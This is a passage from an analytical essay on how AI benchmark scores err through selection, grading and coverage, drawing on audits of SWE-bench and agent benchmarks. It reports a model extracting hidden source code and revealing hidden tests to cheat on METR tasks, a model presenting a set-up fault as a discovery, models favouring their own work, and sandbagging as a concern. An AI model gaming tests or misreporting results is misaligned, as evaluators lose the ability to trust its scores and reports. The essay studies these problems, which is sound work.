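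Grading error is negative when graders reject good work more often than they pass bad work. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws on building Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and reports that tests commonly fail every correct approach except the task author's own. This usually happens when the author bases the tests on one solution instead of on the instructions. Some tests also check for a particular software library that the instructions never mentioned. A model can also fail because of formatting, such as putting a dollar sign before an amount. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output, which can be a challenge in itself.

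Vague instructions have a similar effect. According to Bercovich, authors often begin with a task that models can do and delete words from the instructions until the models fail. The benchmark then looks harder, but the model may only be missing a fact that any employer would have supplied. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-Bench, a test of how well AI agents use software tools. Such faults can make a model score below its actual ability.

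Coverage error is negative when a model does better on hard-to-check tasks than on checkable ones. This could happen in a charity's office where the checkable work is maintaining an old database and the rest is mostly drafting letters and summarising meetings. If 30% of the work is checkable, and the model succeeds on 50% of the checkable tasks and 70% of the others, the coverage error is 0.7 × (50 − 70), or −14 points.

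Errors of opposite sign can cancel. A benchmark with a selection error of −25, a grading error of +15 and a coverage error of +10 gives the right score. An evaluator who compared that score with real work once would conclude that the benchmark was accurate. If the coverage error then grew to +20 for the next model, the score would be 10 points too high, even though the benchmark had not changed.

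### How training can enlarge the coverage error

Coverage error might well grow from one model to the next, because checkable tasks are easier to train on. If training raises success on them faster than on other work, *K* − *H* grows. The table shows a hypothetical model over two rounds of training. The checkable share stays at 30%, and there is no selection or grading error, so the benchmark score equals success on checkable tasks.

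| | Checkable tasks | Hard-to-check tasks | True success | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 33% | 7 points |
| After the first round | 80% | 50% | 59% | 21 points |
| After the second round | 95% | 80% | 84.5% | 10.5 points |

In the first round the benchmark score rises by 40 points but true success rises by only 26. The relation depends on how much of the gain carries over. If *r* is the gain on hard-to-check tasks divided by the gain on checkable ones, then:

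gain in true success = [*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*] × gain on checkable tasks

Here *r* is 20/40, so true success rises by 65% of the benchmark's gain (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). If *r* were 1, the coverage error would stay the same.

The second round shows why the error need not keep growing. Success on checkable tasks cannot exceed 100%, so once it nears that limit, even slow progress on hard-to-check tasks narrows the gap between the two. Training is therefore a reason to expect the coverage error to grow for a while, but only measuring hard-to-check work can show whether it has.

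Training may also affect the other two terms. Grading error grows if the model learns to produce bad work that the grader passes. Selection error can change because the gains are uneven even among checkable tasks. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) grouped 30 AIME questions by how often Olmo 3, a small open model, solved them before reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the easiest group, which the model had initially solved about 23% of the time. Questions that it had failed on all 32 initial attempts mostly stayed unsolved. The same training would therefore have raised scores more on a benchmark with many moderately easy questions than on one with many hard questions.

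### Where the analogy with medicine strains

For some tasks, there is no fact about whether the model succeeded, whereas a patient either has bowel cancer or doesn't, even if no doctor yet knows. Bercovich gives "make this game more fun" as an example of a task that a benchmark should reject because the grading would be subjective. Competent judges could disagree about the result without any of them being mistaken, so *H* depends on who the judges are. If one panel would accept 30% of the model's hard-to-check work and another 50%, true success in the first example is anywhere from 39% to 53%. An evaluator can define *H* as the average over many judges, but that is a decision about what to measure. Where no decision seems justified, the evaluator should report a range, which can be calculated with existing statistical methods.

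The target population is also harder to define. A hospital can enrol every patient who arrives with chest pain, but almost nobody keeps a complete list of the tasks people do at work. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks in finance, industry, healthcare and public administration, states that its 220 tasks are not a statistically representative sample of occupations or of the ways organisations use AI.

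Even with a full list, an evaluator would have to choose what to count. Checkable tasks might make up 30% of a firm's tasks but 50% of its working hours. If success rates within each kind of task stayed the same, counting hours would raise true success in the first example from 46% to 50%. The change is modest because *K* and *H* differ by only 20 points, so each 10-point change in *c* moves *T* by 2 points. If they differed by 60 points, the same uncertainty about *c* would have three times the effect on *T*.

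AI developers can train their models towards a published benchmark, a problem with no real counterpart in medicine, because publishing a study of a blood test doesn't change the test's chemistry. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, compares this to coaching for an IQ test, which raises people's scores but makes the test a poorer guide to how they will do on other tasks. He cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, correctly answered 65% of publicly available physics questions but 26% of newly generated ones. The new questions may also have been harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. Developers can also distort scores downwards. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies and list "sandbagging", or programming a model to do worse on a test than it could, among the newer concerns.

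This limits how long a correction remains useful. Doctors can rely on a good estimate of a blood test's sensitivity for years, as long as the patients don't change much, but an evaluator who finds a 34-point error for one model can't assume the error will be the same for the next.

Capability is also less stable than the accuracy of a laboratory test that technicians always perform in the same way. An AI model's success depends on its instructions, its tools and how many attempts it gets. Bercovich says small changes, such as a different software package version or a slight hint in the instructions, can make pass rates swing, and regards a large swing as a sign that the task may be faulty. Fodor reports that the order of the options in multiple-choice questions could change earlier language models' accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. All the quantities in the formula therefore describe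 a model in a particular set-up. If the benchmark set-up differs from the one people use at work, the evaluator has to measure the effect of that difference separately. Otherwise, one of the three terms will include it.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has an interval scale, on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. The formula does not need such a scale as long as its results are read as counts. A coverage error of 14 points means that the score overstates success by 14 tasks in every 100. But the growth from 7 points to 21 in the training example does not show that the gap between the model's abilities had tripled, because the error also depends on how many tasks were just within the model's reach.

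### The construct-validity critique

Researchers criticised benchmarks on other grounds long before anyone compared them to diagnostic tests. The main criticism concerns construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In 2021 Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, examined GLUE and ImageNet, two influential benchmarks that people treated as measures of general ability. GLUE is a collection of language tasks. Its creators began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down partly by dropping tasks that had licensing problems or complicated formats, or that left models too little room to improve. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. In 2011 about 45% of them came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

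Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience", and for ImageNet the phrase partly describes selection error. Someone who wanted to know how well a system recognises photographs from all over the world could measure success by country and calculate how much the American images had distorted the average. But the paper's main objection is that "language understanding" and "visual understanding" are not sets of tasks, so no sample could represent them and adding more tasks would not help. In the formula's terms, *T* is undefined, so there is no error to calculate.

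*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) offers a way to tell when this objection applies. It separates claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct, which is abstract. Suppose a system does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The claim that it can also solve the linear algebra questions in a textbook is about a criterion, and olympiad results are reasonable evidence for it. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is about a construct and needs much more support. An evaluator would have to show that scores rise and fall with other measures of mathematical reasoning and don't merely reflect something else, such as memorisation.

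The formula applies only to criterion claims. An evaluator can't use it to tell whether a model reached its answers by reasoning or by memory, or whether a name like "reasoning" suits the tasks. Disputes over what a benchmark measures are common. Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the definitions benchmark papers gave for what they measured were contested. The formula also leaves out the consequences of using a test, which Salaudeen and colleagues consider. The EU's AI Act, for instance, refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, so a poor choice of benchmark can put the wrong companies under the strictest rules.

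A validity review, however, usually ends in a verdict rather than a number. Salaudeen and colleagues rate the evidence for several claims based on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as reasonable, insufficient or in need of caution, and describe these ratings as subjective. Their framework covers unrepresentative samples and missing content, but a rating does not show which fault causes more error. The formula does show this. In the first example, better grading would remove up to 20 points of error, and adding hard-to-check tasks would remove up to 14.

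The formula also shows why agreement between benchmarks, such as those in the Epoch Capabilities Index, is limited evidence. Benchmarks that all leave out hard-to-check tasks can share the same coverage error.

Raji and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should assess concrete tasks with a clear scope, and the formula requires such tasks too. A company that says its model "thinks like an analyst" has not named a set of tasks, so nobody can work out how far the model's benchmark score is off. If the company instead says the model can do 80% of the tasks its analysts completed last year, experts can review a sample of those tasks and might find that the model can do only 46%.

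## What automatic graders miss on benchmark tasks

Researchers measure grading error by having a different grader assess the same model's work on the same tasks. Most of the evidence comes from software, because code repositories already have both automated tests and human maintainers who decide which changes to accept.

Much of this research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the grader works. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that a developer resolved with a patch, or change to the code. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees, and the patch must pass all of them. The first set fails on the old code and should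 pass if the fix is correct. The second set passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

METR first measured the error in August 2025, on 18 issues from two large repositories. According to METR's *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of the resulting patches and judged none ready to merge into the project. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, two had other quality problems and one did not do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task. The sample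 is tiny, and mature projects with hundreds of contributors have unusually strict standards.

In March 2026 METR published a much larger study, this time with four real maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR did not tell them who had written each patch. It asked them to overlook missing tests because the models had not been instructed to write any, so the standard was more lenient than in the earlier study.

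Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, though they rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Some rejections therefore reflect a reviewer's taste, and METR allows for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

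On average, the automatic grader's pass rate was 34.9 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterwards. These two gaps determine both rates. If the tests pass *B*% of attempts and the maintainers accept *M*%, then *B* − *M* = 34.9 and *B* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2.

| | Passed by the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
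| Before adjustment | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |

Even after the adjustment, somewhat under half of the patches that passed the tests would have failed review.

The adjusted gap is the better estimate of grading error if maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. METR warns that reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of the projects. If so, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. That alone would put the gap between roughly 16 and 29 points, and METR's standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty. But even 16 points is a large gap, and a gap appeared in all three projects: 18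 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

The maintainers gave three main kinds of reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches did not resolve the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

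How much these rejections matter depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care that it is verbose, but a patch that doesn't fix the bug is useless to everyone. METR also tried a looser standard that accepted any patch the maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The results were very similar, so the gap doesn't come from maintainers rejecting nearly finished patches over minor flaws.

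The difference looks even bigger when METR converts it into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate greatly shortens the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. These horizons are rough, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are fairly similar in length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

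### Weak evidence that the gap was widening

From the oldest model to the newest, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and METR regards it as only suggestive. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap between the test score and the acceptance rate narrowed.

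The gap in percentage points can also widen without any change in the quality of the patches that pass the tests. Suppose maintainers always accept 58% of passing patches. A model that scores 30% on the tests then has a gap of about 13 points, and one that scores 66% has a gap of about 28. The widening gap would show that newer models' passing patches were worse only if maintainers had accepted a smaller share of them.

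METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks that a project normally runs on new code. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and is more than a year older than the current models.

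### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated the maintainer study with 2026 models. The closest substitute, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), uses stricter tests instead of people. It strengthened the tests for about half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in two stages. The first stage added tests for parts of the code that the existing suite did not cover, and the second generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it to fifth place.

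*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) applied the same strengthened tests to the leaderboard of September 1, 2026. For the median agent, 17.7% of the patches that had passed the original tests failed the strengthened ones, and the rate for individual agents ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so the original tests' errors are much larger than the differences used to rank agents. The two analyses are not independent, because both treat the new tests as correct. Those tests also check only behaviour, so a maintainer who objects to clumsy but working code would reject more patches.

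Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks from more than 20 maintainers, with about 40 hours of work on each. A patch passes only if it meets every criterion a maintainer would require for merging. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grader combines hidden tests with a maintainer's written list covering correct behaviour, damage to other code, style and the project's conventions. Cognition claims a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and reports that even the most capable models perform poorly. These results suggest that quality problems persisted in 2026, but they can't show how large the grading error is now, because FrontierCode changed both the tasks and the grader.

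### Good work that graders reject

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where valid work had failed the tests. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. But METR did not choose the patches at random, and an audit by OpenAI suggests that such mistakes are more common on hard tasks.

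OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required one specific implementation. For instance, one test imports a function named *get_annotation*, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that were not in the description. The faulty problems come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. METR's figure is much lower partly because it covers a less difficult mix of issues, and partly because a model's patch can be bad even when the task has an unfair test.

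Unfair tests can also reward memorisation, because a model that saw the answer in training can pass where an equally good programmer who has not seen it would fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's engineers considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised information from the software's release notes, which named a parameter that the tests required.

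OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes an outside audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The best model scored 80.3%, but OpenAI considers only 70% of the tasks sound, so at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

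Faulty tasks are also common outside software. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It looked for unclear instructions, missing software or files, and graders that were wrong, too narrow or too lenient, and found a major problem in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 38.4% in professional work, 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in AI safety. Wang and colleagues excluded benchmarks with subjective scoring, so all of these had a definite right answer or a fixed grader.

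Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings by the agent, and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for all the benchmarks, the share of tasks with a major fault would be closer to 19%. On Terminal-Bench 2, the agent fully identified only 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had found independently.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Grading error doesn't account for all of this increase. Removing tasks also changes the sample, and if the flagged tasks were harder than average, scores would have risen even with perfect grading.

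Two other projects corrected the grading and kept most of the tasks. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines, programs that collect a company's data and reshape it into tables. The grader compares each column of the agent's tables with a reference. Of 81 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, 82.7% contained at least one benchmark error. Zanoli and colleagues made the comparison tolerate harmless differences, such as in rounding or in how true and false are written, and dropped 30 columns whose reference values nobody could derive from the instructions. The same agent's success rate rose from 22.66% to 32.51%. The rise was modest compared with the 82.7% because most of the tasks with benchmark errors also contained mistakes by the agent, and only 33% of the individual column mismatches were the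 benchmark's fault.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects. They found 668 sound as published, corrected 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because the available experts and evidence could not settle them. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam. On questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong, the models gained 30 to 40 points. Some of that gain may come from clearer wording, which makes a question easier as well as fairer.

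Audits of computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs, also find wrongly failed work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the grader had not recognised it. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The rate of wrong verdicts was 21.7% on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, and zero on WorkArena, where a program checks specific records in a business system. The study did not examine runs the benchmarks had passed.

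### Checks that reward doing nothing

Some graders are so weak that an agent can pass without attempting the task. The airline section of τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) describes a test of an agent that returned only empty responses. The grader passed it on these requests because it had made no forbidden change. It scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, scored 35%.

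Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them check outcomes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any. KernelBench tests whether models can write fast low-level code for graphics chips, and it compares the code's output with a reference on random inputs. The inputs were not varied enough, so the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. These figures show what graders let through, but ordinary models don't always exploit such flaws. For example, an agent that honestly attempts every SWE-Lancer job gains nothing from the loophole.

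### When the score depends on how evaluators count cheating

Stronger models find such loopholes by themselves, and evaluators then have to decide how much weight to give a pass. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its older suite of software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. On another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

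METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

The estimates differ so much because the suite has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. A few verdicts on the longest tasks therefore determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%.

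Counting cheating as failure is appropriate for measuring how much acceptable work the model delivers, since no expert would accept an answer obtained that way. But it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loophole had been closed. Counting cheating as success measures neither the model's acceptable work nor its ability to solve the tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat. This is as hard to check as the similar assumption in the Begg and Greenes correction that patients without a biopsy are like those with one. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks.

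METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR having noticed the cheating, since any cheating attempt it missed still counts as a success.

### Which way the errors point

For repository code, automatic scores are too high if the expert standard is a maintainer's approval. The faulty tasks OpenAI found make up about 16% of the benchmark. Even if the models had written a mergeable patch for all of them, correcting for unfair tests would not close a gap of 24 points.

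If a patch only has to work, the errors that raise the score and those that lower it are closer in size. Stricter tests lowered the leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by about 17 points, while unfair tests could have lowered its published score by up to 16. The actual loss from unfair tests is probably well below 16 points, because strong models pass some of them from memory. The published score is therefore probably still too high, though by less than METR's gap suggests.

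Benchmarks that compare an answer with a key are more likely to give scores that are too low than too high. A faulty key or a rigid comparison marks correct work as wrong, while a wrong answer rarely matches a key by accident. Correcting the grading raised scores by 7 to 10 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by 10 points on the data-pipeline benchmark.

It is unclear whether automatic graders overstate or understate the performance of computer-use agents overall. Zhu and colleagues found that careless text matching on WebArena overstates performance by 5.2%, while Dong, Ma and colleagues found that 5 of the 23 WebArena failures they checked were really successes. At that rate, an agent marked as failing half the tasks would score about 11 percentage points too low, which would outweigh the overstatement, but 23 runs are too few to show which error is larger.

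A grader's error can also change direction as models improve, because the same grader can overrate a weak model and underrate a strong one. Cheating works against this shift by raising strong models' scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a more capable model may cheat more.

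## How models do on tasks that only experts can judge

The coverage error would remain even if grading were perfect. It depends on *K* − *H*, the difference between a model's success on checkable work and on hard-to-check work. To measure that difference cleanly, a researcher would give one model both kinds of task, matched in subject, length and required background, and have experts judge all the results by the same standard. Existing studies do only parts of this, so they are better evidence of the difference's direction than of its size.

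### METR's judgement tasks

METR's update of November 20, 2026 covers both checkable tasks and tasks that only experts can judge. Kinniment and colleagues based the 27-hour horizon on the checkable tasks, including some that METR expects to take people far longer than those in its original suite. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

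METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America makes two claims about the first task that seem to conflict. It reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both claims can't be true if the bar is usefulness, but they can be if the bar is lower, for instance if a design can be competent without being worth running. In that case, the best models have improved a lot in a year but still produce nothing METR would use. It would also help to know how often METR's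 researchers find one another's designs useful. Human designs would probably not all pass either, since software maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged.

The philosophical task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of arguments rated by people. METR (2026) used it in September as one of five tests of Claude Opus 5.5. A program can compare a model's ratings with the human ones, so testing another model takes little extra work. But the human ratings are opinions, which makes them another imperfect reference standard, and a model that correctly disagrees with a mistaken rating loses marks.

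In June, METR (2026) saw a similar contrast within a single model, Claude Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, though it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. That is only one task, but a test suite could hardly detect this fault, because whoever writes the suite has already chosen the measure of success.

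METR now limits some of its conclusions to verifiable tasks. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", which is a claim about *K* alone. METR based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

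### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first set of Epoch's Automation Reports. The tasks fall into five categories and include graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Graders mark each result by hand against a rubric that lists the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task.

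In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. In November Hong reported results for six models, including the successors to those two. The table shows the scores next to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The October index figures come from Lee, and the later ones from Epoch's November publications.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average rubric score |
|---|---|---|
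| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |

The two older models nearly tied on the index and tied on Epoch's work. The two newer models also roughly tied on the index, but differed by 17 points on Epoch's work. If the tasks and rubrics stayed the same between the two reports, OpenAI's newer model did better than its older one on the index but no better on Epoch's work, while Anthropic's newer model did better on both.

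The 17 points may not all come from hard-to-check work. Epoch's tasks include coding, and Lee found that the older Anthropic model led on software benchmarks (167 to 164) while OpenAI's held the record in mathematics. A newer pair with the same strengths could tie on the index but differ on an office's mix of tasks, even if every task were checkable. But the older pair had those strengths too, and they scored the same. The average is also sensitive to single tasks. With five equally weighted categories, scores of 85% and 0% in one category would alone produce a 17-point difference.

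None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, so Fable 5.2's success rate was zero, even though its work satisfied 82% of the rubric's criteria. The coverage error depends heavily on which figure is used for *H*. If a model succeeds on 90% of checkable tasks and 70% of the target population is hard to check, using the 82% rubric score gives a coverage error of 0.7 × 8, or about 6 points. Using the success rate of zero gives 0.7 × 90, or 63 points. The zero follows from the definition of the expert standard. The 82% may be a better guide to how much repair the work needs, though Hong and colleagues warn that models may be earning the easier points on the rubric.

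The score of zero is uncertain. If each of the five categories had held only one task, a model with a true success rate of 45% would still have had a 5% chance of failing all of them. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing tasks that models can do lowers the score, as it does when benchmark designers filter for difficulty.

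Hong also compared the models with a lower standard, that of a contractor, which two Claude models met when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

One failure from October shows why such work needs an expert reader. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. The code had run and the numbers were accurate, so an automatic check of either would have found nothing wrong, and someone had to notice that the set-up had caused the result.

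In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgement or learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples to follow when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, but it crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer produced a simple one. Comparing the two kinds of task is useful because Epoch judged both by its own working standard, which removes much of the grading error. However, the tasks also differ in ways other than how easy they are to check.

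Epoch could not have saved the graders' time by having the models do the grading, because Hong found that the models ranked their own output above better human work.

### Judging proposals and choosing experiments

Two studies of research judgement reach opposite results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with experts' labels. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models work on open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions.

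| | *TASTE* | *TasteVal* |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 92 pairs of proposals | 8 research tasks |
| What the model sees before it answers | The two proposals | Results of the experiments it has chosen |
| What counts as success | Agreeing with experts' labels | Making progress with little computing |
| Human comparison | Estimated 77% agreement | Best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts |
| Model's result | 60% agreement for the best model | Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient |

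In *TASTE*, the best model scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. It had therefore covered 10 of the 27 points between guessing and the human level, or 37%. Even that gain is doubtful, because with 92 pairs the 95% confidence interval around the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, and the best of several models tends to have benefited from luck. The interval excludes the human estimate, though that estimate must have some error too.

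In *TasteVal*, an efficiency of 2.3 means that the model would need about 43 hours of computing to match a result that took the best expert attempt 100 hours. The comparison is demanding because it uses the best human attempt on each task, not the average one. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Feedback is a more plausible explanation for the contrast than subject matter, since both studies concern AI research. An experimenter who chooses badly soon sees a disappointing result and can try something else, so good research choices can come partly from correcting bad ones. A judge comparing two proposals on paper gets only one attempt, with no chance to correct it. The outcome in *TasteVal* is also a measurement, so its results are close to checkable even though the research is open-ended.

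Feedback could help in training as well as during the task, because developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model at anything with a measured outcome, including the efficient use of computing. If Opus 5.5 leads because it sees results as it works, its lead should disappear when it has to plan every experiment in advance, but some of the lead should remain if it comes from training on similar problems.

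Other differences between the studies prevent a firm conclusion. They tested different models, and recognising a good proposal may be a different skill from devising a good experiment. A better test would be to carry out both proposals in pairs like those in *TASTE*, then compare how well models and experts had predicted which would turn out better. The task would stay the same, but predictions would be judged against results instead of opinion. This would be expensive, and it might take years to learn whether some proposals were good.

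Feedback doesn't help a model that misreads it. GPT-6 Astra had results from its pilot experiment but mistook a fault in the set-up for a discovery. In *TasteVal*, a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, which may have spared the models some mistakes of this kind. Opus 5.5's lead is therefore good evidence that it can choose experiments well when another agent makes sure they run properly, but weaker evidence that it can do research alone.

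### Whether training on checkable tasks carries over

Researchers can test directly whether skills carry over by training a model only on checkable tasks and having experts judge its work on other tasks before and after the training.

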